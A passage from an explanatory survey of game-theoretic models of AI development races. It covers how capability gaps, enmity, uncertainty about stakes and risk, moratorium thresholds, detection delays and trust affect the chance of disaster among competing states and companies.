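The two effects of a gap can differ greatly in size. In the example, a gap multiplies the risk by six when enmity is high, but lowers it only from 6.76% to 6.73% when enmity is 0.5. The leader deploys partially in either case, so the risk barely changes when the gap makes the laggard wait. A gap lowers the risk more when it makes the leader wait too. In another setting from the paper, each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level, and enmity is 0.3. If full deployment carries a 22% risk, both states wait when there is a gap but deploy partially when tied. The overall risk is then 3.7% with a gap and 8.7% with a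 tie.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that a country outside the race may do better to reduce enmity between the competitors than to change the gap between them. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk, but the effect of changing the gap depends on quantities that an outsider would find hard to measure. They mention that an outsider could help a hostile laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but they caution against reading the result as general advice.

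### Why the original model gives a different answer

In the public-information case of the original model, a narrow gap is always more dangerous than a wide one, because the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so the laggard never deploys anything and its recklessness does no direct harm.

Stafford and colleagues change how the race ends. Their laggard can try to finish at any time without having to outperform the leader, and the leader's greater knowledge doesn't make that attempt less likely to work. They call these assumptions crucial, and one case in their model illustrates why. When the leader reaches level 3, it wins for certain before the laggard can act, and the laggard's recklessness becomes harmless again.

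Adding luck to the original contest doesn't have the same effect. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a laggard can win from behind, but its chance shrinks as the gap grows, and in the earlier example equal rivals were still in far more danger than unequal ones. Roussel and colleagues also use a single contest that involves chance, in which two states either race or pause. Both tend to race when they are nearly equal. When the gap is wider, under some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome they call "Subversion".

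Whether a tie is safer than a gap also depends on how often an attempt ends the race. In the main example, most attempts fail harmlessly, so going first is worth little and tied rivals have no reason to choose the riskier version. In the setting with faster learning, a level-2 version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time, so whoever goes first nearly always ends the race. If full deployment carries a 20% risk in this setting, tied rivals both choose it, and the overall risk is 21%, compared with 10% when there is a gap. The original model's finding that close races are more dangerous therefore still holds when one attempt is likely to end the race and hostility is too low for the laggard to take the risk of deploying early.

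### Safer technology, riskier race

Research that makes a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because states choose when to deploy and which version. In the setting with faster learning and an enmity of 0.3, the overall risk is 3.7% when full deployment carries a 22% risk, because both states wait while there is a gap. If researchers cut that 22% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have, and the overall risk rises to 17%. Even if researchers cut it to 5%, the lowest value possible in this setting, the overall risk would be 5.3%, still above the original 3.7%.

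The leader here also has a motive for haste, which is to pre-empt the laggard. Full deployment carries a 16% risk and partial deployment a 5% risk, and the leader would choose partial deployment if it could count on the laggard to hold back. Since the laggard will deploy, the leader chooses full deployment, which is more powerful, gets the first attempt and will probably end the race before the laggard can act.

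Stafford and colleagues call the wider effect risk compensation. They find that it is less of a problem between bitter rivals, who may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, so safer technology means fewer disasters. Between less hostile rivals, a safety improvement has to be larger before it does more good than harm. For example, they write that major powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and that a partial improvement might persuade governments to go ahead while serious risks remain. They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful alternative safe so that states choose it instead.

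### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is secrecy. It assumes that each state always knows both states' knowledge levels. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that this is unlikely in real races, since the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme were both highly secret. The assumption affects the main result because the laggard gambles only when it is sure enough that it is losing. A state that wrongly believed itself behind could take the same gamble against a rival that was no further ahead. A laggard that didn't know how far behind it was might hold back in cases where it would deploy in the model.

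The model also assumes that each state learns at the same fixed rate, whatever its rival does and however much it spends. In AI, some of a laggard's progress may come from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese developers build at home from those they derive from the United States, for example by training on the outputs of American models or using smuggled chips. They argue that the relevant measure for pacing is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If a laggard depends heavily on the leader, it will learn more slowly when the leader waits, so the leader will lose less by waiting than the model implies.

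The states cannot make their restraint conditional on each other's past behaviour either, because Stafford and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on current knowledge levels. This rules out agreements enforced by the threat of resuming the race, such as the technology-sharing pacts that Stafford and Trager (2022) study in *The IAEA Solution*. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so their results, including the percentages above, assume that the states coordinate on the safest equilibrium. They found that this assumption matters most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state will then hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

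Changing some of the model's other simplifications affects the results less. Stafford and colleagues find similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although the leader then has no reason to deploy early to stop the laggard from causing one. The results are also largely similar when even the highest knowledge level carries some risk.

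## How does doubt about the prize or the danger change safety choices?

Real governments and companies don't know exactly what victory is worth or how likely each choice is to cause a disaster, although the competitors in the models so far do. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that doubt about whether the leader will win usually makes a race safer. Doubt about the prize or the danger can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on who has the doubt and whether they resolve it before they choose.

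### Doubt about what winning is worth

Suppose the teams in the original model don't know their enmity e, which is how much they would mind losing. If they all share this doubt and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff, the doubt doesn't change their safety choices. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, so its average payoff depends only on the average of e. A team that thinks e is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1 behaves as if e were 0.8.

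The doubt matters if the teams resolve it before they choose their safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but the result follows from their no-information formula, s = µ/(en), capped at 1. The table applies the formula to two teams with a capability range of 1.

| Possible enmity, at equal odds | Risk if the teams stay in doubt | Risk if they learn it is low | Risk if they learn it is high | Average risk if they learn first |
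|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 1 | 37.5% | 16.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 or 1 | 16.7% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

In the first row, learning the truth makes the race safer on average. Safety is inversely proportional to enmity, so learning that enmity is low reduces the risk by 21 percentage points, while learning that it is high raises the risk by only 12.5. In the second row, learning the truth makes the race more dangerous on average. The teams already reach full safety at an enmity of 0.5, so learning that it is 0.2 can't make them more careful, but learning that it is higher still makes them less careful.

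Teams may also know their own stakes but not their rival's. If each team's enmity is independently 0.6 or 1, and each knows only its own, solving the same trade-off numerically gives safety levels of 74% for the less hostile type and 60% for the more hostile one. Two teams that knew they were the same type would choose 83% if both were less hostile and 50% if both were more hostile. Not knowing the rival's type makes the less hostile team less careful, because its rival may be cutting corners, and the more hostile team more careful, because it may face a cautious rival that it will probably beat anyway. The average risk is 34%.

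The spread of private stakes also matters in contests without a disaster. In one model in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), each player privately knows its own cost of effort, and average effort depends on both the mean and the variance of those costs.

Risk aversion is the remaining reason doubt about the prize can matter. Suppose the two teams in the table value each outcome at the square root of its payoff. If enmity is certain to be 0.8, a rival's success is worth 0.45 to them, and the risk of disaster is 10%. If enmity is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, a rival's success is worth only 0.32 on average, and the risk is 27%. Doubt about how bad it is to lose makes losing worse for these teams, so they take more risks to avoid it. Doubt about how good it is to win would have the opposite effect, because it makes winning less attractive.

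An outside observer would struggle to tell from competitors' behaviour whether they think the prize is large or that a lead is likely to win it. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, equally capable states choose a safety level of 2/(em), so doubling enmity has the same effect as doubling decisiveness. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an observer can likewise infer from the speed of the race only the product of the prize's share of industry value and the contest's sensitivity to arriving early.

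### When pausing serves a country's interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that each country would do better to race whatever its rival did. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for this to be false. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races and wins causes a disaster with probability 15%. A country that pauses is slower but can still win, and causes no disaster if it does. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get −C.

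The winner depends on the capability gap, on who is racing, and on σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. σ determines how much luck affects which state wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10. They describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula doesn't include that doubt, because one of the states always wins. Adding it would not change the states' best choices. If there were some chance that neither state could build superintelligence, whatever they did, the differences between their payoffs would all shrink in proportion.

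Let r be the risk from racing (0.15), and let q be the chance that the rival wins when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause, given that its rival pauses, if

C ≥ (qW/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) − 1.

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (q(1 − r)W/r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) − 1.

With equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Losing is worth 0 when W = 1, so meeting the lower threshold requires the gap in value between defeat and disaster to be at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. In the original model's terms, enmity must be at most 0.39 to meet the lower threshold and at most 0.10 to meet the higher one.

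The thresholds differ so much because a state that pauses alone gives up much of its chance of winning but makes disaster only slightly less likely. If the rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% and creates a 12% risk of disaster. If the rival races, a state that pauses lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but the risk falls only from 15% to 12%, since the reckless rival will probably win.

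Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". Two equal states both race if they put the loss from disaster below 1.6 ("Preemption"), and both pause if they put it above 8.9 ("Safe Harmony"). Between those values, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause ("Trust").

A capability gap changes this pattern. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it pauses once C reaches about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard pauses too only when C reaches 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome called "Subversion". Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium, whereas equally capable states would still need to trust each other until C reached 8.9. The gap therefore makes a moratorium harder to start but more secure once the cost of disaster is high enough.

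### How much the thresholds depend on the numbers

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such answers give only a rough idea of how risky one country's race would be. The table shows how the thresholds for equal states change with this risk estimate and the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause even if the rival races |
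|---|---|---|
| Main example: 15% risk, σ = 0.1, W = 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More luck, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk, with a smaller gain in speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% risk, with the same gain in speed | 6.8 | 32 |

The last two rows differ because the model uses one number, 15%, for both the danger of racing and how much faster a racing state goes. Reducing it to 5% therefore makes racing less effective as well as less dangerous, so a state that pauses alone gives up less and the second threshold falls. If racing becomes less dangerous but brings the same speed, both thresholds rise steeply. Whether a country should pause alone depends heavily on how much speed it could gain by taking risks, which no one has measured reliably.

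Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They point to open letters by experts in 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that people were taking the danger more seriously, but not whether they had come to think a disaster more likely or more harmful, or how governments weigh that harm against the value of winning.

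The result also depends on what a pause means. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause, so a pause gives up the prize altogether. Mutual pausing is then an equilibrium if the chance of disaster is at least W/(W + D), where W is now the value of winning and D the harm from disaster. This threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At a 15% chance, a disaster would have to be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The corresponding figure in Roussel and colleagues' model is 1.6, largely because states that pause in that model still expect to win half the time.

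Neither model covers states that are unsure how dangerous racing is, but the moratorium formulas can be extended to do so. Risk-neutral states that share the same uncertainty again act on the average risk. For two equal states with C = 3 and the speed gain from the main example, a mutual pause is stable if racing carries a risk of at least 9.7%. We assume that the states pause whenever a mutual pause is stable.

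If states think the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, they act on the average of 15% and pause. If they learn the true risk first, they race in the half of cases where it is 5%, which raises the overall chance of disaster from zero to 2.5%. But if they think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, the average is 8% and they race. Learning the true risk first would lead them to pause when it was 15%, cutting the overall chance of disaster from 8% to 0.5%. Better estimates of the danger can therefore make disaster less likely when states would otherwise have raced, but more likely when they would otherwise have paused.

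### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan argues that once a race is under way, the cost of a shared disaster deters nobody. In this model, two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work, at a cost I. If it works as intended, the first state to deploy gains its value V, and in the extreme case the other gains nothing. If it doesn't, both states lose D. The chance that it works depends on the time τ that the states have spent on safety research:

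π = 1 − exp(−λτ).

Here λ is the safety learning rate. If λ were 0.2 per year, five years of research would give a 63% chance of success, and ten years would give 86%.

A state that deploys first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. If its rival deploys first, its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so going first is better when V exceeds I/π, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds a higher value, the survival threshold, which is (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because a state there deploys even though its expected payoff is negative.

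For example, if I = 1, D = 10 and the states have done five years of research at the rate above, the preemption threshold is 1.6 and the survival threshold is 7.4. If AGI is worth 5, the first state to deploy expects −1.5 and the other expects −3.7. If D rises to 100, the payoffs become −34.6 and −36.8, so going first is still better by 2.2. The survival threshold rises to 60, while the preemption threshold stays at 1.6. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without changing when anyone deploys. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies can also end up racing at an expected loss if the market is large enough.

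Only the severity of the disaster cancels out; its probability still affects the decision, since a dangerous system is less likely to deliver the prize. If five years of research gave a 30% chance of success instead of 63%, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.3. Doubt about the learning rate, λ, also raises the threshold, but by less. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, rather than known to be 0.2, diminishing returns to research reduce the average chance of success after five years to 59%, and the threshold rises to 1.7.

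This weakens Tan's prediction that a limited AI accident would do little to slow a race because it would only raise estimates of D. An accident might also convince both states that their systems are less likely to work safely, which in Tan's formula would make them wait for a larger prize.

The cancellation also depends on what the rival is about to do. Tan compares going first with going second and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. In the example with D = 10, going first is worth −1.5 and going second −3.7, but each state gets 0 if neither deploys. A state in the suicide region therefore has a reason to deploy only if it expects its rival to deploy soon.

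*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes both possibilities. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and if either accelerates, both lose an amount c. The first country to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and x is the chance that a country with a normal programme beats one that accelerates. If its rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan. But if the rival holds back, accelerating causes the loss, and mutual restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, for example, c must exceed 1.6.

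Even when a rival accelerates, the harm from a disaster can still affect a country's decision. It does in Roussel and colleagues' model because a careful state sometimes wins and prevents the disaster. The size of a disaster therefore deters a country only if the country's own restraint can make the disaster less likely.

### Believing oneself the safer developer

The cancellation also fails if a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The state then expects going first to reduce the chance of disaster, so the advantage of going first grows by D times the difference between the two chances of success. Tan calls this increase the saviour premium. It lowers the preemption threshold to (I − D × difference)/π, where π is the state's estimate of its own chance of success.

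In the example with D = 10, a state that thinks its AGI is two percentage points more likely to work than its rival's has a threshold of 1.3 instead of 1.6. If D is 100, the same belief makes going first better than following even if AGI is worth nothing, because the state would accept the cost I just to stop its rival from deploying. The more such a state fears a disaster, the earlier it deploys, so an accident that made disasters look worse would lead it to deploy sooner.

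By the same formula, if a state thinks its own system is less safe, fear of disaster gives it a reason to let its rival go first. If both states judged their relative safety correctly, at most one would have a saviour premium. The problem arises when each believes its own system is safer. As evidence that developers reason this way, Tan cites arguments by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that their own participation makes AI development safer. These arguments fit the theory, but a company with purely commercial motives would also make them.

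Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a different disagreement, about how much spending it takes to make AI safe. In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and knows that its rivals have different beliefs about the cost of safety. A developer counts as more safety-conscious if it thinks safety is harder to achieve. Giving a developer cheaper computing power usually makes a disaster less likely if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes a disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

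### Not knowing where the danger begins

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who know that a technology becomes catastrophic above some level of power, but not what that level is. Each player chooses how powerful to make its technology. If anyone crosses the threshold, everyone suffers the disaster. Otherwise, they compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technology are more likely to win it.

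The risk depends only on the most reckless player. Anyone more cautious gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless. The player who values winning most, relative to avoiding disaster, determines which levels of recklessness can be equilibria. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk by holding back alone. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, which players might reach if they can coordinate.

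In one example, the chance of disaster rises in proportion to the power of the technology. Suppose there are two players, a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and doubling a technology's power multiplies its odds of winning by eight. Polborn's formula then gives a 6.7% chance of disaster. If the danger rises twice as steeply with power, the players choose technology half as powerful, and the chance is still 6.7%. The same holds for any steepness at which the players stop short of maximum recklessness. Safety research that made each level of power less dangerous would therefore lead the players to choose more powerful technology, without reducing the chance of disaster.

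The cost of a disaster matters in this model, unlike in Tan's. If that cost were ten times as large relative to the prize, the chance of disaster would fall to 0.7%. A player who goes further than the others creates additional risk, whereas Tan's states face the same risk whichever of them deploys.

Polborn assumes that all players agree on the odds, and does not vary how much they know about the threshold. Still, the model implies that learning the threshold's exact position could remove the danger, because the players could all stop just below it and none would gain by crossing into certain disaster. Information about the technology could therefore make a race safer, even where information about a rival's capability makes it more dangerous.

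Competitors sometimes cancel out only part of a safety improvement. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Full-speed development carries an assumed 75% chance of disaster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their speed, this would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise the share from 50% to 61%, which cancels out about a quarter of the improvement and leaves the chance of disaster at 66%.

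The reason the laboratories race depends on the chance of disaster, which is assumed to be 75%. At that level, their impatience and disregard for the risk to others explain only a small part of their speed, so competition for the prize must explain most of it. Below about 12%, a month's delay prevents so little harm that they would go at least as fast with no prize to compete for. Without knowing the chance of disaster, we therefore can't be sure that reducing competition would slow them down.

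An unknown threshold can also describe a race that unfolds over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that know the hazard rate at each level of technology, where the danger comes only from advancing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this is equivalent to a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. Each company can stop at any time and keep earning from what it has already built. When the risk is low compared with the extra profit from advancing, a company continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

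## Can rivals who watch each other stop in time?

When competitors can see each other stop or slow down, each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Two 2026 models by Fudenberg and Koh allow this, unlike the original model. In *Racing to Ruin*, from July, a company that stops can never start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances. In both models, companies that observe each other quickly can end a race, but only if the danger is large enough compared with the profit from advancing. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company must also think it likely enough that the other would respond to its restraint.

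Both models measure danger by the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per year, for example, the chance of a disaster within a year is 18%. A disaster strikes everyone and permanently ends both companies' profits.

### How one company can end the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, two identical companies start level and advance at the same fixed speed until they stop. After stopping, a company still earns from what it has built, and its profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. The hazard rate depends on how advanced the frontier is and drops to zero once both companies have stopped.

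Suppose the companies are level when one of them stops. The other considers continuing for a short time ε.

1. Its technology improves slightly, which raises its profit from then on by a proportion aε. Here a is the proportional gain from scaling, the rate at which a company's own progress increases its profit.
2. With probability λε, where λ is the current hazard rate, there is a disaster and the company loses all its future profit.
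3. It therefore continues if a is greater than λ, and otherwise stops.

The discount rate cancels out because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profit. The stopping bound is the level of technology at which λ reaches *a*.

Now suppose that both companies are still racing when they reach the bound, and that each sees immediately what the other does. If either stops, continuing is no longer worth the risk to the other, so it stops too. Each company can therefore end the danger by stopping. If it continues while its rival is also racing, it accepts a risk that would outweigh the gain even if the rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes the frontier past the bound.

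Before the bound, a company has no such power. If it stops early, its rival still gains by advancing, so the company falls behind and the danger continues. Instant observation therefore limits how far the race goes, but it doesn't let the companies stop when that would be best for both.

### How far competition pushes the frontier

One example in *Racing to Ruin* shows how large the difference can be. The companies divide a market according to the logistic contest function used earlier, with levels of technology in place of performance and shares of profit in place of chances of winning. Decisiveness, m (γ in the paper), determines how much business a lead attracts. The prize that a company shares in also grows with its own technology, at a rate β. When the companies are level, the proportional gain from scaling is β + m/2, where m/2 comes from taking business from the rival. The hazard rate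 starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, so the stopping bound is

ln((β + m/2)/λ₀)/κ.

With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, moving from no contest (m = 0) to m = 1 raises the bound from about 1.0 to about 3.5. The chance of a disaster before the frontier reaches the bound rises from 22% to 78%.

If the companies advance together, each keeps half the market, so they benefit only from the growth of the prize, and both would do best to stop at 1.0 whatever m is. At the paper's discount rate of 0.1, going on to 3.5 lowers each company's expected profit by about 31%. Neither can prevent this by stopping at 1.0, because the other would then gain at a rate of 0.8 from continuing and face a hazard rate of only 0.3.

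The frontier doesn't always reach the bound. It must go at least as far as a company would go if its rival had never left the starting point. When m = 1, that minimum is 1.9, and the frontier can stop anywhere from there to 3.5. Fudenberg and Koh calculate one equilibrium in which the companies know which of them is to stop first. In that equilibrium, both companies reach the bound when m = 1. Once m exceeds about 1.8, one company stops early and the other continues alone for a while, but stops short of the bound.

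A more profitable market can shorten the race because the rule compares proportional gains. In another example, where better technology lowers the companies' production costs, the bound falls from 0.59 to zero as the market demand parameter rises from 5 to 9, because companies that already earn high margins gain proportionally less from cutting costs further. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead describe an expected-loss race in large markets. The results differ partly because companies in *Racing to Ruin* already have profits to protect, while companies in the other model are competing to reach AGI first.

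### When stopping leaves some danger behind

The bound depends on the assumption that the danger ends when both companies stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that persists at the highest level the technology has reached, as it might if the danger came from using powerful systems as well as from building them. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard rate. If λ′ is the speed at which the hazard rate is rising and r is the discount rate, the bound is where

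a = λ′/(r + λ).

A severe but constant hazard cannot stop the race under this rule, because λ′ is zero. Adding the same amount to the hazard rate at every level even prolongs the race, since companies that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect. In the market-share example with m = 1, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4, while tied companies gain 0.8 from scaling, so there is no longer any bound. The earlier conclusion that greater danger makes companies stop sooner therefore holds only if stopping makes them safe.

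The race can also go further if two active companies create more danger than one. In that case, a company that stops makes it safer for its rival to continue, and the bound depends on the danger from a single company. If one company creates half as much danger as two, the bound in the same example rises from 3.5 to 5.2.

### Slow detection

Next, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption of instant observation. A company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and doesn't learn when the rival stopped. Until the news arrives, the company that stopped loses profit to a rival that is still improving, and the hazard continues because the frontier is still moving.

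If we measure time in years, a company's own progress in the main example raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 per year (a), and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25 (d). The discount rate is 0.1. The hazard rate is constant at 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, so the companies are past the stopping bound from the start. For every unit of current profit, an immediate joint stop is worth 10 to each company, and racing until disaster is worth 1.18. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never finds out.

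Stopping first is better than racing until disaster if the rate at which news arrives is above

ra/(λ − a + d),

which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 years. With a delay that long, there is only about a 6% chance that the news arrives before a disaster. The gamble still pays because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Companies need faster news if they are more impatient or gain more from their own progress. They can manage with slower news if the hazard rate is higher, because endless racing is then less attractive.

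If the average delay is longer than 15 years, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster. They might still avoid it by stopping at the same moment, if each expected the other to do so. With a shorter delay, the companies in this example stop racing in every equilibrium, unless a disaster comes first.

The companies may still go some way past the bound. Each would like the other to stop first, because the one that continues builds a lead until news of the stop arrives. But a short delay leaves little time to build a lead, and both risk disaster for as long as they hold out. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the expected distance past the bound is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

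### Doubt that the rival would respond

So far, each company has been certain that its rival is rational and will stop when it no longer gains from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that either company might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. The possible outcomes fall into three zones depending on the level of trust, and the table shows these zones for the same example with an average delay of two years.

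| Trust | Chance that the rival is rational | What rational companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 8.7% | Never stop |
| Medium | 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop together or never stop |
| High | Above 17.4% | Can still stop together; two rational companies cannot both be certain to race forever |

In the medium zone, neither company would stop first, but both are willing to stop at an agreed moment. In the high zone, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to keep racing. This limits how often two rational companies race until disaster, but doesn't rule it out. If each company has a 50% chance of being rational, the probability that two rational ones never stop is at most 4.4%.

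The percentages in the table are low because racing is worth so little at this hazard rate. Rational companies would show restraint at these levels, but the race could still be unsafe. At 50% trust, there is a 75% chance that at least one company is the type that never stops, in which case disaster is certain whatever the other does.

Faster detection can at first destroy restraint. A company that has agreed to stop at a set time might continue until it sees that its rival has stopped. Waiting keeps the company from falling behind if the rival never stops, but if the rival did stop, it prolongs the danger until the news arrives. Faster news shortens that period and makes waiting more attractive, but if both companies wait, neither stops.

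Suppose trust is 8.3%. With an average delay of four years, waiting has an expected cost of 0.49 and an expected benefit of 0.40 per unit of current profit, so a rational company stops as agreed. With a delay of two years, the cost falls to 0.38, so the company waits and the agreement fails. The average detection delay has to fall below about seven months before a company at this level of trust is willing to stop first.

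In this example, faster detection does this harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. If trust is higher, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting becomes too tempting. If it is lower, the companies could not have agreed to stop together anyway. The result is a reason for caution about small improvements in monitoring between companies that deeply distrust each other, but it is a weak argument against monitoring in general. The model also does not explain how such companies would agree on when to stop.

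### Slowing down to let safety catch up

Stopping permanently is a lot to ask of a company, and Fudenberg and Koh note that their stopping bound no longer applies if companies can resume. A threat to resume could support an earlier stop, but it could also keep a race going longer. In their paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can each choose any speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate either stays constant or rises with the distance between the frontier and the threshold.

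Racing means always advancing at full speed. Pacing means keeping the frontier at the threshold, so that capability grows only as fast as safety. If the frontier is already above the threshold, pacing starts with a pause. No shared rule sets the companies' speed, so pacing works only if each company finds it worthwhile.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make endless racing as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. As before, a is the gain from a company's own progress and d is the damage from its rival's. For companies that start level at the threshold, there are three regions.

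- Below (1 − g)(a − d), only racing is an equilibrium.
- From (1 − g)(a − d) to (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is the speed a company gives up by pacing. A company that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)a in profit growth. If both pace, each escapes some damage from its rival's progress, so each gives up only (1 − g)(a − d). When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − d), racing is more profitable for both. When it is above (1 − g)a, slowing down is more profitable for a company even if its rival never slows down.

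The middle region is a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, with a = 2, d = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the region covers effective hazards from 0.5 to 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 for racing together.

These results refine the original model's conclusion that enmity makes a race more dangerous. Rivalry makes restraint harder when it increases the reward for getting ahead, but can make it easier when it only increases the harm from the other's progress. Raising d, the damage from a rival's progress, lowers the middle region's lower limit and leaves its upper limit unchanged, so pacing becomes possible at hazard rates where racing was previously the only equilibrium. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, stronger competition also raises the gain from a company's own progress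 and pushes the stopping bound outwards.

Safety research that moves the threshold faster lowers both limits and makes pacing easier to sustain. But research that makes the technology less dangerous above the threshold can encourage racing, much as safer technology did in the model of Stafford and colleagues. With the numbers above, pacing is possible at a constant hazard rate of 0.6, but racing is the only equilibrium at 0.4. If the companies had been pacing, cutting the rate from 0.6 to 0.4 would replace a safe outcome with an eventual disaster.

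### What a leader gives up

In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is ahead must let the other catch up. The laggard advances at full speed, which adds no danger as long as the leader stays at the threshold. Once they are level, both pace.

In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, suppose the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, the distance a company covers at full speed in a tenth of a unit of time. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Letting the laggard catch up is worth 0.370 if both then pace, but only 0.340 if the laggard keeps racing. The leader's decision therefore depends on whether it expects the laggard to keep racing after catching up.

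A larger lead makes this sacrifice greater. If the lead is more than about 0.29, racing forever is worth more to the leader than letting the laggard catch up immediately. In the original model's public-information case, a wide gap makes the leader more careful, but here it can make the leader less willing to slow down, because the laggard can always catch a leader that does. A leader also refuses to wait if the frontier is already too far above the threshold, because it would lose too much growth and face too much danger before safety caught up.

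Threatening to race forever after any breach doesn't let companies sustain pacing at lower hazard rates than they could without the threat. Each company can guarantee itself at least the value of endless racing by advancing at full speed, so no threat can make it accept less. However, Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which companies that consider past behaviour can do better than steady pacing by taking turns to advance.

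### Progress hidden until deployment

Companies usually develop a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a new capability becomes public. In their setup, profits and danger depend only on what the companies have deployed, so an unreleased model matters as a lead that the rival cannot yet see.

Pacing is impossible, however short the delay, if the effective hazard is in the lowest region, and possible whatever the delay if it is in the highest. In the middle region, pacing is possible up to a maximum delay, provided the hazard rate always stays below (1 − g)a. The table applies the paper's formula to the same example, with a constant hazard rate above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a company at full speed takes to multiply its profit by 7.4 if its rival stands still.

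| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
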